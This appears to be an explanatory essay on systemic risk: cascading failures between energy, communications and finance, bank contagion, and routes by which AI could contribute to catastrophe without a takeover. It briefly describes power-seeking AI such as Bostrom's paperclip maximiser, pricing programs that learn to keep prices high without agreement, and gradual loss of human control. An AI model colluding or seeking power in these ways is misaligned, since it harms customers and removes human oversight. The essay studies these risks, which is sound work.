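If a system needs every part to work and each part independently has a 1% chance of failing, a system with 10 parts has a 9.6% chance of failing and one with 100 parts has a 63% chance. If each of the 100 parts has an independent backup, the system's chance of failing drops to about 1%, because a part and its backup must both fail. If every backup has the same flaw as the original, the chance stays at 63%. Complexity is therefore dangerous mainly when people remove the backups or make them too similar to the originals.

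Manheim argues that businesses have good reasons to keep little spare capacity. A spare machine costs money every year but is useful only in a rare emergency. A company also can't lose more than it owns, even if its failure would do far more damage to others, so it spends less on safety than would be best for society. Resilience, like clean air, benefits everyone, but few people will pay for it.

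Moderate precautions can even hide the problem. By preventing most small failures, they give people the confidence to build more on the same weak parts. Meanwhile, the older alternatives disappear. A family farm once needed a blacksmith, draft animals and people to run it, and could often borrow from a neighbour. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialised computer chips and software on distant servers. If the servers fail, a dairy farmer may not know how much feed is in stock, and the workers who kept paper records may have retired. By the time a serious failure reveals the weakness, returning to the older methods could be impossible.

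Even careful companies can miss a shared weakness that leads to a common-mode failure. Carmakers had tried to reduce the risks in their supply chains, but when the 2011 tsunami in Japan closed a pigment factory, they discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint depended on it. The Spectre security flaw was another common-mode failure, affecting computer processors from different manufacturers because they all used the same general technique to save time.

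Under Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", continued technological development will also lead to disaster by default, but for a different reason. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is an invention that destroys the civilisation that makes it, unless people change how they govern themselves. An example would be a weapon that anyone could make in a kitchen and that was as destructive as a nuclear bomb, because governments couldn't stop everyone who wanted to use it.

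Manheim thinks a civilisation might collapse without discovering a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Satellite navigation, online accounting and just-in-time delivery are all useful, and none is especially dangerous, but people can come to depend on the combination for survival. Better policing might stop a murderer with a homemade bomb, but it wouldn't make a supply chain less fragile. Manheim recommends more research into technologies that increase resilience.

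The two hypotheses also differ in how bad a disaster they predict. According to *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a forum summary of Bostrom's paper, he counts a civilisation as devastated if at least 15% of the world's population dies or global economic output falls by more than half for over a decade. This threshold is well short of extinction. Manheim writes of "complete collapse", so his claim needs more evidence.

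Part of Manheim's claim is less striking than it looks, because almost any constant risk leads to near certainty over an indefinite period. With a 0.1% chance of collapse each year, the cumulative chance reaches 63% after 1,000 years and 95% after 3,000, even if nothing becomes more fragile. His more interesting claim is that the annual risk rises as technology develops. He gives plausible reasons, but his examples are mostly of costly disruptions, and he says the risk is probably not yet critical.

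### Connections also keep people alive

Connections also bring food, medicine and spare parts to places that have lost their own. Suppose ten regions each have an independent 10% chance of losing their entire harvest in any year. If they don't trade, each region starves about once a decade. If they share all their food equally and can manage on 80% of a normal harvest, one or two failures no longer cause hunger anywhere. But each year there is a 7% chance that three or more harvests fail, and then all ten regions go short together.

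Trade has made hunger in each region less frequent and usually much less severe, but it has also raised the chance that all ten regions go hungry in the same year from one in ten billion to 7%. Arnscheidt and colleagues accept this trade-off and illustrate it with a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. Tying them together makes each ladder much less likely to fall, but it also means that if one falls, they all do.

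The ladders exaggerate the danger, because people can respond while a failure is spreading by rationing food, sending aid or temporarily cutting a connection. In the example of the ten regions, three failed harvests in one year leave everyone with 70% of their usual food, which is serious but much better than three regions having none. Connection makes the worst outcome worse only if it creates new losses as well as sharing out existing ones, as when export bans stop food from reaching people who could have bought it.

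During the COVID-19 pandemic, air travel helped to spread the virus and health systems everywhere came under pressure at once, but governments and companies also developed vaccines at exceptional speed. Lawrence and colleagues say that health systems eventually returned to roughly their earlier state, though with exhausted staff and more misinformation about vaccines. This recovery is evidence of considerable resilience, even if health systems may be weaker when the next pandemic comes. It also suggests that the systemic account explains how a crisis becomes global more convincingly than why it would become permanent.

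### What would count against the systemic account?

Critics can reasonably object that saying "everything is connected" doesn't help predict which failure will spread, or how far. When *Synchronous failure* appeared, its co-author Carl Folke said in Stockholm Resilience Centre's *A new landscape of global crises* (2015) that it was increasingly clear how tightly energy, food, water, climate and finance are connected. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer the objection, and Folke himself called for more research on how the connections work.

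The objection becomes more serious when supporters of the systemic account say that complex systems are bound to surprise us. They can then treat a crisis as confirmation of their view and a quiet decade as a sign that the danger is still building. The agent-centred account has a similar weakness if its supporters treat fewer observed AI failures as a sign that AI systems are hiding them.

Arnscheidt and colleagues could fairly defend their four categories as a conceptual framework that is useful for thinking and for organising research. But that defence doesn't apply to their claim that vulnerability is growing, which is about the world and could be false.

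Lawrence and colleagues have a better answer, which is that triggers are largely unpredictable but researchers can measure stresses, much as a forester can measure how dry a forest is without knowing where lightning will strike. If they are right, similar triggers should do more damage where stresses are higher, and recovery should take more time and money. This is a fair test only if researchers make their predictions in advance, because Lawrence and colleagues list 14 stresses acting on nine global systems, and after almost any crisis someone could find one that had been getting worse.

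Manheim makes the most testable claims. He says his hypothesis would fail if new technologies favoured robustness over efficiency in every critical system, if resources became so abundant that people could easily build in resilience, or if hidden weaknesses became easy to find. His argument that fragility can grow into collapse depends on further conditions, which also suggest what to look for.

| Claim | What would count against it |
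|---|---|
| Efficiency is reducing resilience in at least one critical system | In all of them, shocks of a given size do less damage and recovery gets faster |
| People can't find the important weaknesses in time | Inspectors regularly identify weak points before they fail, and owners fix them |
| Preventing small failures allows larger ones to develop | The largest failures become smaller as small failures become rarer |
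| People lose the ability to return to simpler methods | Operators who lose a modern system quickly switch to an older one |

The first claim is hard to refute because one fragile system is enough to support it. Manheim mentions agriculture, communication and transport as critical systems, but a fair test would need a complete list of such systems before anyone collected the data.

The absence of a worldwide collapse so far is only weak evidence about how likely one is. If the risk were 0.5% a year, the chance of getting through 80 years without a collapse would be 67%. If the risk were ten times lower, that chance would be 96%. The historical record is not enough to clearly distinguish between these two levels of risk, although the difference in outcomes would be large over a few centuries.

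Smaller failures are more informative because there are many more of them, and researchers can compare their size, causes and recovery times over decades. But they may not show what happens in a much larger failure. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge says that work on systemic risk rarely engages with worst-case outcomes. A steady increase in the damage from blackouts or banking crises would support the claim that systems are becoming more fragile, but it would not by itself show that such a failure could kill hundreds of millions of people.

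## What part could AI play without any AI taking over?

AI could contribute to a global catastrophe without any AI system seeking power. Criminals could use it to attack electricity grids, many services could depend on one model that fails, and automated traders could trigger chain reactions among themselves. People could also slowly lose their say over institutions that no longer need them, even if nothing breaks. Some of these harms have already happened on a small scale. The evidence that they could combine into a collapse from which humanity never recovers is much weaker.

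### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could lead to existential catastrophe. In the "decisive" hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event kills everyone or causes an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. Kasirzadeh's main example is Bostrom's paperclip-making superintelligence, which uses the computers it acquires to get better at acquiring more, until nobody can stop it.

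On the "accumulative" hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Many ordinary AI systems cause the disruptions, and each affects only part of society at first. Kasirzadeh compares the process to greenhouse gas emissions, which do little harm individually but add up. She allows for partial recoveries, so on her view a good year wouldn't prove the danger had passed.

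Kasirzadeh also aims to connect the debate about existential risk from AI with the debate about AI ethics, which are usually kept separate. In 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to speak about existential risk from AI, told CNN that the ethical concerns of another AI researcher, Timnit Gebru, were not "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh thinks this separation is a mistake. If misinformation, surveillance and job losses can make a society easier to topple, they belong in an account of existential risk.

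Kasirzadeh cites Ord as evidence that the decisive view is the conventional one, because he takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" and not a set of events whose combined effect is bad. But Ord is explaining what counts as a catastrophe, and we can infer little from his remark about how long one takes to arrive. A society could decay for fifty years before reaching a point after which it could not recover. Kasirzadeh's own hypothesis includes such a point, when the trigger arrives. She also quotes Ord describing climate change as a gradual process, so he disagrees with her less than he first appears to.

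An agent-centred catastrophe could also develop slowly, since Carlsmith's power-seeking AI might spend years selling useful services. The hypotheses differ more clearly in whether one system causes the catastrophe or many do. Even this difference doesn't fully match the terms "decisive" and "accumulative". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines systemic AI risks as threats that no single actor intended, and lists both decisive and accumulative kinds.

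### From separate harms to a "perfect storm"

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, propaganda adapts to each person who sees it, and faked messages from friends are hard to tell from real ones. Criminals use hijacked household devices to attack power grids. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The United States and China lead rival blocs with separate technology and financial systems.

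Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them divided, which makes it harder to restore order. Errors in AI systems spread to hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and the damage may become irreversible.

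| Step in the scenario | What supports it | What Kasirzadeh assumes |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes or worsens separate harms | Governments have used spyware against political opponents in Greece and Poland, and researchers have tested whether AI for drug discovery could help to design chemical weapons | The harms grow much larger by 2040, and governments fail to contain them |
| The harms reinforce one another | Studies have found that people censor themselves when they expect surveillance | The combined effect is large enough to weaken whole societies |
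| An attack blacks out three continents | Failures spread through grids in North America and Europe in 2003 | Attackers can defeat several separate grids at the same time |
| Markets crash and people riot | Trading programs have set off chains of automated responses | Markets collapse instead of pausing and reopening |
| Cooperation fails and wars spread | Kasirzadeh offers no specific evidence | Governments turn on one another instead of cooperating to restore power |
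| The collapse is permanent | Kasirzadeh offers no specific evidence | Survivors cannot rebuild |

The evidence is strongest for the early steps, but even there it is mixed. Elected governments have used spyware against their opponents, for instance, but spyware doesn't need AI to work. The last two steps, which turn a terrible crisis into an existential one, have the least support.

The scenario also involves agents. Kasirzadeh describes the attack on the grids as "orchestrated" but never identifies the attacker. It could be a criminal gang, a hostile state or a group of AI systems, and defenders would need to respond differently to each. Her argument doesn't strictly depend on an attack, because a storm or a software fault might also be the trigger, though a storm wouldn't hit three continents at once.

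It would be unfair to treat a thought experiment as a forecast, since any detailed story is unlikely to happen exactly as told. If each of the six steps had an even chance of following from the ones before, the whole sequence would have a probability of only 1.6%. Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that many other sequences lead to the same outcome, and they may be right. Kasirzadeh also says there is "no inherent reason" to consider the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. That leaves the comparison open and doesn't imply that the two are equally likely.

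She answers two objections. One is that civilisations have often collapsed without causing human extinction or a permanent loss of civilisation. Like Liu and colleagues, she replies that the modern world is far more integrated than earlier ones, and she gives COVID-19 as an example. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a collapse would stay local, but it doesn't explain why the survivors would never rebuild. The pandemic is also an awkward example, because most of the systems it disrupted recovered.

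The other objection is that nobody could track so many small disruptions or predict their combined effect. Kasirzadeh calls the complexity an advantage because it gives researchers a reason to look for critical thresholds and early signs of instability. But nobody has set those thresholds yet. She leaves that to later work and admits that researchers are uncertain how different feedback loops interact. Her proposed computer simulations could show which assumptions matter most, but if a simulation relied on guesses about public trust, its results would mostly reflect those guesses. For now, the hypothesis is more useful for deciding what to measure than for estimating the danger.

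### Making other dangers worse

AI could also matter without causing a collapse. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue that AI systems already in use or close to it can raise the probability of catastrophes that have other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. This claim is more modest than Kasirzadeh's and easier to defend, because it doesn't depend on a long chain of failures that starts with AI.

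They trace AI's effects through power and information. Rivalry over AI could increase tension between nuclear-armed states and encourage developers to neglect safety. If the chance of a nuclear war this century were 5% and an AI arms race raised it by a fifth, AI would add one percentage point to the risk, even if every AI system worked as its makers intended. Surveillance tools could help a repressive government stay in power indefinitely, which would be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition if the regime were global.

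The information route is through social media, where AI systems choose what people see and often favour posts that make them angry. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point to the conspiracy theories about vaccines that spread online during COVID-19. In a deadlier pandemic, such distrust could lead to many more deaths because quarantine and vaccination only work if enough people cooperate. Polarised politicians may also find it harder to pass laws about long-term dangers.

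They tentatively judge that AI's effect on relations between states deserves particular attention, because it bears on five of the six sources of existential risk they consider. They admit that counting connections in a diagram is a speculative way to compare dangers, since one strong link could easily matter more than five weak ones. They also deliberately say little about AI's benefits, such as faster detection of cyberattacks. Their argument therefore shows how AI could raise existential risk, but doesn't establish whether it does so overall.

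Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen barely discuss infrastructure. They include cyberattacks only because these might worsen relations between states, whereas in Kasirzadeh's scenario an attack on the grid sets off the whole collapse. For them, a continental blackout is dangerous mainly because it might start a war, but in Kasirzadeh's view it could be dangerous enough without one. Which view is right depends largely on how many people a long blackout would kill.

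### Shared models and interacting machines

AI can make infrastructure more fragile if many services rely on the same model or provider. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) notes that a few leading models and datasets dominate the field. A hospital, a bank and a water company may buy AI tools from three different suppliers without realising that all three run on the same model.

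Suppose a hospital uses one AI service to schedule staff and keeps another as a backup, and each is unavailable 1% of the time. If they fail independently, the hospital will have neither for about 53 minutes a year. If both run on the same model and always fail together, it will have neither for more than three and a half days a year. The hospital pays for two services either way, and it may not discover whether they fail together until the first serious outage.

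A shared error can be worse than an outage, because people may not notice it. For example, grid operators in six countries might use the same model to forecast demand, and the model might underestimate how much electricity people will use in an unusual heatwave. All six would then keep too few power stations ready on the same evening. An operator who is short of power can normally buy some from a neighbour, but this time the neighbours would be short as well. This would be a common-mode failure. The shortages would share a cause rather than spread from one country to another, so better barriers between the six grids wouldn't prevent them.

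In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist on this distinction and add that correlated failures are not by themselves evidence of a cascade. But the two can occur together. In the heatwave, for example, the shortage could overload lines and start a cascade that cuts off the phones engineers need. Sienicki and Sienicki also accept that AI can make services more reliable by spotting faults early, provided operators keep independent alternatives.

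Those alternatives matter because an AI tool can become too useful to switch off. A company may have the legal right to disconnect a faulty system and easy access to its computers, but no staff who remember how to do the work without it. Operators might then leave the faulty system running because stopping it would do more immediate harm, even though the AI hasn't resisted shutdown or made any threats.

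Another danger is that AI systems that are safe alone may be unsafe when they interact. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov examine an imagined electricity network in which AI agents run household appliances, trade power, and help to manage national grids and the links between countries. They chose electricity because it combines a fast-moving market with equipment that people need to survive.

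One of their examples begins with a slightly optimistic forecast for renewable energy. Several trading programs treat it as a signal to buy, and the price of electricity contracts rises a little. Other programs buy because the price is rising, which pushes it up further. News sites then report the trend, and the programs treat the reports as more good news. Each program has followed a sensible rule, yet the price no longer reflects the cost of generating power or how much people need. A sudden power station failure, or traders taking their profits, can then make the price crash.

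Darius and colleagues have reasonable evidence that traders follow one another. They cite the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010 and a study that found similar herding in energy markets during extreme swings in the oil price. The rest is more speculative. They explicitly assume that AI agents will act at every level of the grid, but human operators still run the control rooms. A price crash also wouldn't cause a blackout unless the disruption spread from the market to the physical grid.

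Home batteries that all respond to the same electricity price could damage a grid that has little spare capacity. If a million homes each start charging a battery at 5 kilowatts when the price falls, demand jumps by 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The price then rises, all the batteries stop charging, and the cycle begins again. Engineers could greatly reduce these swings by giving each battery a random delay of a few minutes, which suggests that some dangers of this kind will be fairly cheap to fix once someone has noticed them.

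In another of their examples, competing power companies use pricing programs that learn to keep prices high, although no manager has agreed to fix prices. Customers pay more than they should, but the power stays on and the grid has no technical fault.

### When systems keep running but stop serving people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend this worry to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and governments have served people partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have reasons to keep people reasonably content. If AI does most of the work and provides most of the tax revenue, those reasons become weaker. People could gradually lose influence even if no AI system rebels.

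Two AI researchers described versions of this idea earlier. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), Paul Christiano worried that AI would help people to pursue what they can measure at the expense of what they want. A police force might greatly reduce the number of reported crimes without making anyone safer. In 2021, Andrew Critch described a "production web" in which automated companies trade mainly with one another and outgrow their human-run competitors, until they use up resources that people need to live.

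This differs from fragility in a way that matters for policy. When a fragile grid fails, everyone knows. In a disempowered society, the grid could be more reliable than ever but might supply data centres first and leave households the remainder. Spare transformers and backup generators would protect people against outages but not against disempowerment. They might even make disempowerment slightly worse, since people have less reason to keep their own skills and alternatives when the automated system never fails.

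The main criticism is that people would notice and object while they still owned the companies and elected the governments. If AI systems reliably do what their users ask, millions of people could ask them for help understanding and stopping what was happening. Voters could tax automated companies or reserve certain decisions for humans. On this view, gradual disempowerment is a serious political problem, but people would have many chances to correct it.

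Supporters reply that competition could make those chances hard to use. A company that insists on human managers may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country may fear that if it slows down, its rival won't. A loyal AI would help its owner compete, so it could make the shared problem worse. Legal rights also offer little protection if people can no longer use them. A town council may have the right to cancel its contract with an AI provider, but it would struggle to do so if nobody on its staff can run the water system.

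The reply shows that obedient AI isn't enough to prevent disempowerment. It doesn't show that the loss of power would be permanent, because governments have faced competitive pressure for centuries and have still passed laws against child labour and pollution. Supporters need to explain why people wouldn't act early, while they still have power, and why they couldn't act later. It is fairly easy to imagine why people wouldn't act early. It is harder to explain why they couldn't act later, and that inability is what would turn a bad political arrangement into an existential catastrophe.

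### From disruption to a permanent outcome

Sienicki and Sienicki make this demand of every route from AI to existential catastrophe. They consider three permanent outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse, and disempowerment. For routes that involve a disaster, they ask for evidence that AI starts a dangerous process, that it has serious effects in the real world, that these spread widely, and that attempts to stop them fail. They also ask for evidence that the result is a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation and that people fail to preserve or rebuild what they need. The steps may overlap or happen in a different order, but each needs its own evidence.

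An AI-driven attack on a power company might be evidence for the first two steps, but it wouldn't show that blackouts could spread between continents, let alone that survivors would fail to rebuild. Similarly, the attack on Hugging Face is evidence only for the early steps of the agent-centred account.

Disempowerment needs a different chain because it may not involve a disaster. AI systems first take over important decisions, then people lose meaningful influence, and finally they lose any realistic way to get it back. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that delegation alone does not prove that this has happened. People keep control of a task they delegate if they can still replace the system and know how to manage without it.

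They keep the routes separate in a simple formula:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

E is any of the three permanent outcomes, and C is an AI-related catastrophe on the scale of civilisation. Q is the probability that humanity avoids all three outcomes if the catastrophe happens. The last term covers permanent outcomes that occur without such a catastrophe, including gradual disempowerment.

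Invented numbers can show how the formula works, since Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate any of these values. If the chance of a catastrophe is 10% and Q is 95%, the first route contributes 0.5%. If gradual disempowerment contributes another 1%, the total is 1.5%. If stronger infrastructure then halves the chance of a catastrophe and leaves Q unchanged, the total falls only to 1.25%, because the contribution from disempowerment stays at 1%. If disempowerment contributed much less, the same work on infrastructure would remove nearly half of the total risk.

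The formula also shows why Q, humanity's chance of recovering from a catastrophe, is a misleading measure of progress on its own. Suppose better grids prevent most of the milder catastrophes, so that the chance of any catastrophe falls from 10% to 2% and the risk from that route falls from 0.5% to 0.4%. The world is safer, but Q falls from 95% to 80% because the remaining catastrophes are worse on average.

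A formula can't supply the missing evidence, and nobody can observe a permanent outcome in time to learn from it. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore suggest studying smaller questions, such as how often operators detect a dangerous fault in time, how often they stop it, and how well essential services recover. A power company could, for instance, turn off its AI tools for a weekend and see whether the staff could run the network without them. Such tests would be useful, but even an excellent result would only show that one company could cope while its neighbours, suppliers and phones were all still working.

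## How does failure spread between energy, communications and finance?

Failure spreads between energy, communications and finance because each needs something that the others supply. In the simplest mathematical models, two networks that depend on each other can collapse suddenly after damage that either would have survived alone. Models that follow the physics of electricity give more mixed results, because communications can spread a failure but also help engineers stop one. Most of this work covers the first minutes of a failure or ignores time altogether, so we can learn little from it about the weeks in which generators run out of fuel.

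### Four kinds of dependence

*Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001) sorts the links between infrastructures into four kinds. A link is physical if one system needs another's material output, as a coal-fired power station needs the railway that brings its coal. It is cyber if a system needs information, as when grid operators rely on computer readings from distant substations. It is geographic if parts of several systems are so close together that one local event can damage them all. Any other link is logical, and usually works through human decisions.

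One of their examples, extracted on a Penn State World Campus course page, is a bridge that carries both a power line and a fibre-optic cable. Neither needs the other, but damage to the bridge may disable both. Geographic dependence therefore leads to common-mode failures, while physical and cyber dependence lead to cascades. In their example of logical dependence, cheap petrol encourages people to drive on holiday, which causes traffic jams even though no equipment has broken. A rush to withdraw cash during a blackout would also be a logical dependence.

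The Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016) notes that most analyses concentrate on physical and cyber links and pay less attention to the other two kinds. These analyses can therefore easily miss panic and hoarding, which could matter a lot in a long emergency.

Many dependences also run only one way, like a cinema's dependence on the grid. CIPedia's *Interdependency*, an entry in an online reference work on infrastructure protection, says that mutual dependence "seldom occurs". Electricity and communications are probably the most important exception.

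### Following one outage

Suppose the continental blackout begins on a weekday evening. Phone masts switch to batteries, and the larger exchanges and data centres start their diesel generators. At first, callers may notice only that the network is busy. As the batteries run down, coverage shrinks to places where the phone companies have paid for more backup.

Some payments stop much sooner, because many shops have no backup power. A card payment usually needs electricity at the till, a data link and a working computer at the bank, so customers might be unable to pay by card even while the bank's data centre runs on its generators. Cash still works, but cash machines also need electricity and a data link. Most people can therefore spend only the notes they already have, and they may prefer to keep those if they expect a long blackout.

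Fuel connects these problems. Filling stations use electric pumps, so in a power cut they may have plenty of petrol but no way to sell it. Fuel depots need some way of getting paid and phones to arrange deliveries. The generators at phone exchanges and banks depend on those deliveries, as do some power stations.

| System | What it needs from the others | What buys time | What could end the reprieve |
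|---|---|---|---|
| Communications | Electricity for masts, exchanges and data centres | Batteries and diesel generators | Batteries run down, and fuel deliveries stop |
| Payments | Electricity and data links | Cash, and generators at banks | People hoard notes, and cash machines stay off |
| Fuel | Electricity for pumps, phones to arrange deliveries, and payments | Stocks in tanks, and generators at some depots | Stocks run out, or nobody can pump them |
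| Electricity | Fuel for power stations, and communications to restart them | Stored fuel, and private communication links with their own batteries | The links fail before engineers finish the restart |

Each reserve delays a failure but doesn't remove the dependence that causes it. If engineers restore the grid before the reserves run out, they prevent most of the later failures. In a longer blackout, several reserves may run out close together because they all started to drain on the same evening. The length of a blackout can therefore matter more than the number of people who lose power on the first night.

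### Why two networks can collapse suddenly

In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) modelled mathematically how failure spreads between a network of power stations and a network of computers. Each power station needs one particular computer to control it, and that computer needs the station's electricity. A node, meaning a power station or a computer, works only while it is connected to the main cluster of its own network, the large group of nodes still linked together. When a node stops working, so does its partner.

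A single network shows how the calculation works. Suppose the links are random, each node has k links on average, and an accident leaves a share p of the nodes intact. Let P be the share of all nodes that still work. A node works if it is intact and at least one of its links leads to the main cluster. On average, kP of its links do, and for random links the chance that none does is e^(−kP). So

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))

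When P is very small, 1 − e^(−kP) is almost equal to kP, so the equation becomes P ≈ pkP, which can hold only if pk is close to 1. The main cluster therefore shrinks smoothly to nothing as the damage grows and p falls towards 1/k. If the average node has four links, a shrinking main cluster survives until 75% of the nodes have gone.

With two fully dependent networks, a power station needs a link to the main cluster of power stations, and its computer also needs a link to the main cluster of computers. Both conditions must hold, so the probability appears twice:

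P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

When P is very small, the right-hand side is now about pk²P², which is far smaller than P. The two sides can't be equal, so the networks have either a fairly large working cluster or none.

To find the breaking point, write x for kP and rearrange the equation:

pk = x / (1 − e^(−x))²

The right-hand side has a minimum of 2.4554, at x = 1.2564. If p falls below 2.4554/k, the only solution is P = 0. Just before that, the working share is still 1.2564/k.

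| Average of four links per node | Single network | Two fully dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| Damage at which the main cluster disappears | 75% of nodes | About 39% of nodes |
| Working share just before it disappears | Close to zero | About 31% |
| Working share after the loss of about 39% of nodes | About 54% | Drops from about 31% to zero |

Slightly more initial damage can make the difference between survival and total collapse, but the collapse can take many rounds. Suppose an accident removes 40% of the nodes, slightly more than the pair can survive. The working share falls to 53% when the power network breaks up, to 43% when the computer network does, and then to 39% and 36%. For the next several rounds it falls by only about one and a half percentage points each time, and an observer might reasonably think the worst was over. Then the losses accelerate, and by about the fifteenth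 round nothing works.

Hubs, which are nodes with unusually many links, generally help a single network survive random damage. Buldyrev and colleagues found that they make dependent networks more vulnerable to it, when the average number of links is the same. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other, so a major power station could stop because one minor computer lost its connection.

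Full dependence is a strong assumption, and batteries weaken it. Suppose that only a share d of the nodes need their partners and that the accident destroys the same share of both networks. The same reasoning then gives

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))(1 − d·e^(−kP))

This equation describes full dependence when d is 1 and a single network when d is 0. A sudden collapse is possible only if d is greater than one third. If d is one fifth and the average node has four links, the networks shrink gradually and hold together until about 69% of the nodes have been lost.

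But d, the share of nodes that need their partners, can rise during a blackout as batteries run down. Suppose half the nodes fail on the first day. While only a fifth of the nodes need their partners, about 37% of all nodes can keep working. If every node later needs its partner, the networks collapse without a second accident. This is a good reason not to judge a system's safety by how well it copes on the first day.

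*Recovery of Interdependent Networks* (Di Muro, La Rocca and colleagues, 2016) models a cascade in which engineers can repair failed nodes next to the main cluster while the failure is still spreading. Above a critical probability of repair, the cascade stops and the whole system recovers. In a real blackout, however, the engineers would need fuel, phones and spare parts, so the probability of repair might itself fall as the cascade spread.

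### Partial failures

In Buldyrev's model, a node either works or doesn't. Another method, the inoperability input-output model, deals with systems that lose part of their output. Haimes and Jiang (2001), in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures*, based it on the economist Wassily Leontief's tables of what industries buy from one another. "Inoperability" is the share of a system's normal output that is missing, so 0 means that it works normally and 1 means that it has stopped. The equation is

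q = Aq + c

where q is the list of final losses, c is the list of direct losses, and A is a table of how much each system depends on the others. An entry of 0.6 means that the complete loss of one system would cost another 60% of its output.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that power depends on communications by 0.2. Communications depend on power by 0.6 and on finance by 0.1. Finance depends on power by 0.5 and on communications by 0.6. If a storm destroys 30% of the power supply, the losses are

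power = 0.2 × communications + 0.30

communications = 0.6 × power + 0.1 × finance

finance = 0.5 × power + 0.6 × communications

At first, communications lose 18% of their output and finance loses 15% because of the lost power. Finance then loses another 11% and power another 4% because of the lost communications, and the extra losses get smaller with each round. Total losses settle at about 35% for power, 24% for communications and 32% for finance. Finance therefore loses more than twice the 15% caused directly by the lost power, mostly because it also relies on communications.

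A calculation like this can help to compare defences. If phone companies bought enough batteries to cut their dependence on power from 0.6 to 0.3, the losses would be about 32%, 12% and 23%. The batteries would also protect banks, but the phone companies would pay for them, so they would probably buy too few, as Manheim's argument about spare capacity implies.

Crowther and Haimes (2005) recommend the method as a quick and inexpensive way to estimate economic losses. Its simplicity also limits it, because every estimated loss is proportional to the original damage. If the storm destroyed 60% of the power supply instead of 30%, all three estimates would double. If it destroyed 90%, the estimated loss of power output would be 104%, which is impossible. The method has no thresholds, so it can't reproduce the sudden collapse in Buldyrev's model.

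The dependence figures are also unlikely to stay fixed. A phone company may keep running through a brief power cut but lose almost all service once its batteries are empty. *Dynamic Inoperability Input-Output Modeling of a System of Systems* (Clavijo Mesa, Di Maio and Zio, 2025) extends the method to infrastructures that can be in several states, including partial and full inoperability. This is more realistic but requires more data about how each system behaves under stress.

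Economists have raised a broader objection. Dietzenbacher and Miller (2015), in *Reflections on the Inoperability Input-Output Model*, describe the method as a straightforward use of standard input-output analysis, though potentially a very relevant one. Oosterhaven (2017), in *On the limited usability of the inoperability IO model*, argues that the method omits most of a disaster's positive indirect effects, such as the extra sales one cement works may make when a flood closes another, and tends to overestimate the negative effects it includes. He concludes that governments shouldn't use it to decide which industries to protect first. The batteries in the invented example would still help, but a government would need better evidence before ranking them above other defences.

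### How banks absorb small losses and spread large ones

Banks can also bring one another down even when their equipment works, because they owe each other money. As the example of Bank A suggested, sharing a bank's losses among several lenders helps only if the lenders can afford them. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) shows how large losses can be before sharing them stops helping.

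In their model, each of n similar banks normally earns a and owes v to creditors with first claim on its money, such as depositors and staff. That leaves a − v per bank to absorb losses, or n(a − v) for the whole system. If the banks owe each other enough and can't raise money by selling long-term investments early, dense links are the safest arrangement when one bank suffers a sudden loss smaller than n(a − v), but among the most dangerous when the loss is larger.

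Imagine ten banks that each earn 50 and owe 47 to their depositors and staff. Each also owes 100 to other banks and expects to receive 100 from them. Every bank has 3 to spare, so the limit for the whole system is 30. The table compares three ways of arranging the debts between banks.

| Loss at one bank | Every bank owes every other bank | Each bank owes only the next in a ring | Two separate groups of five, densely linked inside |
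|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 bank fails | 6 banks fail | 5 banks fail |
| 40 | 10 banks fail | 10 banks fail | 5 banks fail |

When the loss is 20, the bank that suffers it uses its own 3 and leaves the others 17 short. If it owes money to all nine, each loses about 1.9 and survives. In the ring, the next bank bears the entire 17. It can absorb only 3, so it fails and passes on 14, and the failures continue until a bank can absorb the remaining shortfall. When the loss is 40, the ten densely linked banks don't have enough money between them to cover it, and they all fail.

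Separating the banks into two groups would save five of them from the larger loss. But the failed bank's depositors and staff would lose 25, compared with 10 if all ten banks were linked, because fewer banks would share the damage. If the loss were only 20, separation would also cause five banks to fail instead of one. A regulator who wanted to divide the banking system would therefore need some idea of how large a loss to expect.

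Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England had called such systems "robust-yet-fragile" in 2009, and Acemoglu and colleagues gave his conjecture a precise form. The result depends on how debts work. A bank pays its lenders no more than it owes after a good year but may pay them nothing after a terrible one, so good and bad years don't cancel out. If they did, as in models where effects are strictly proportional, a ring would be as stable as any other arrangement in which the banks all have equal debts.

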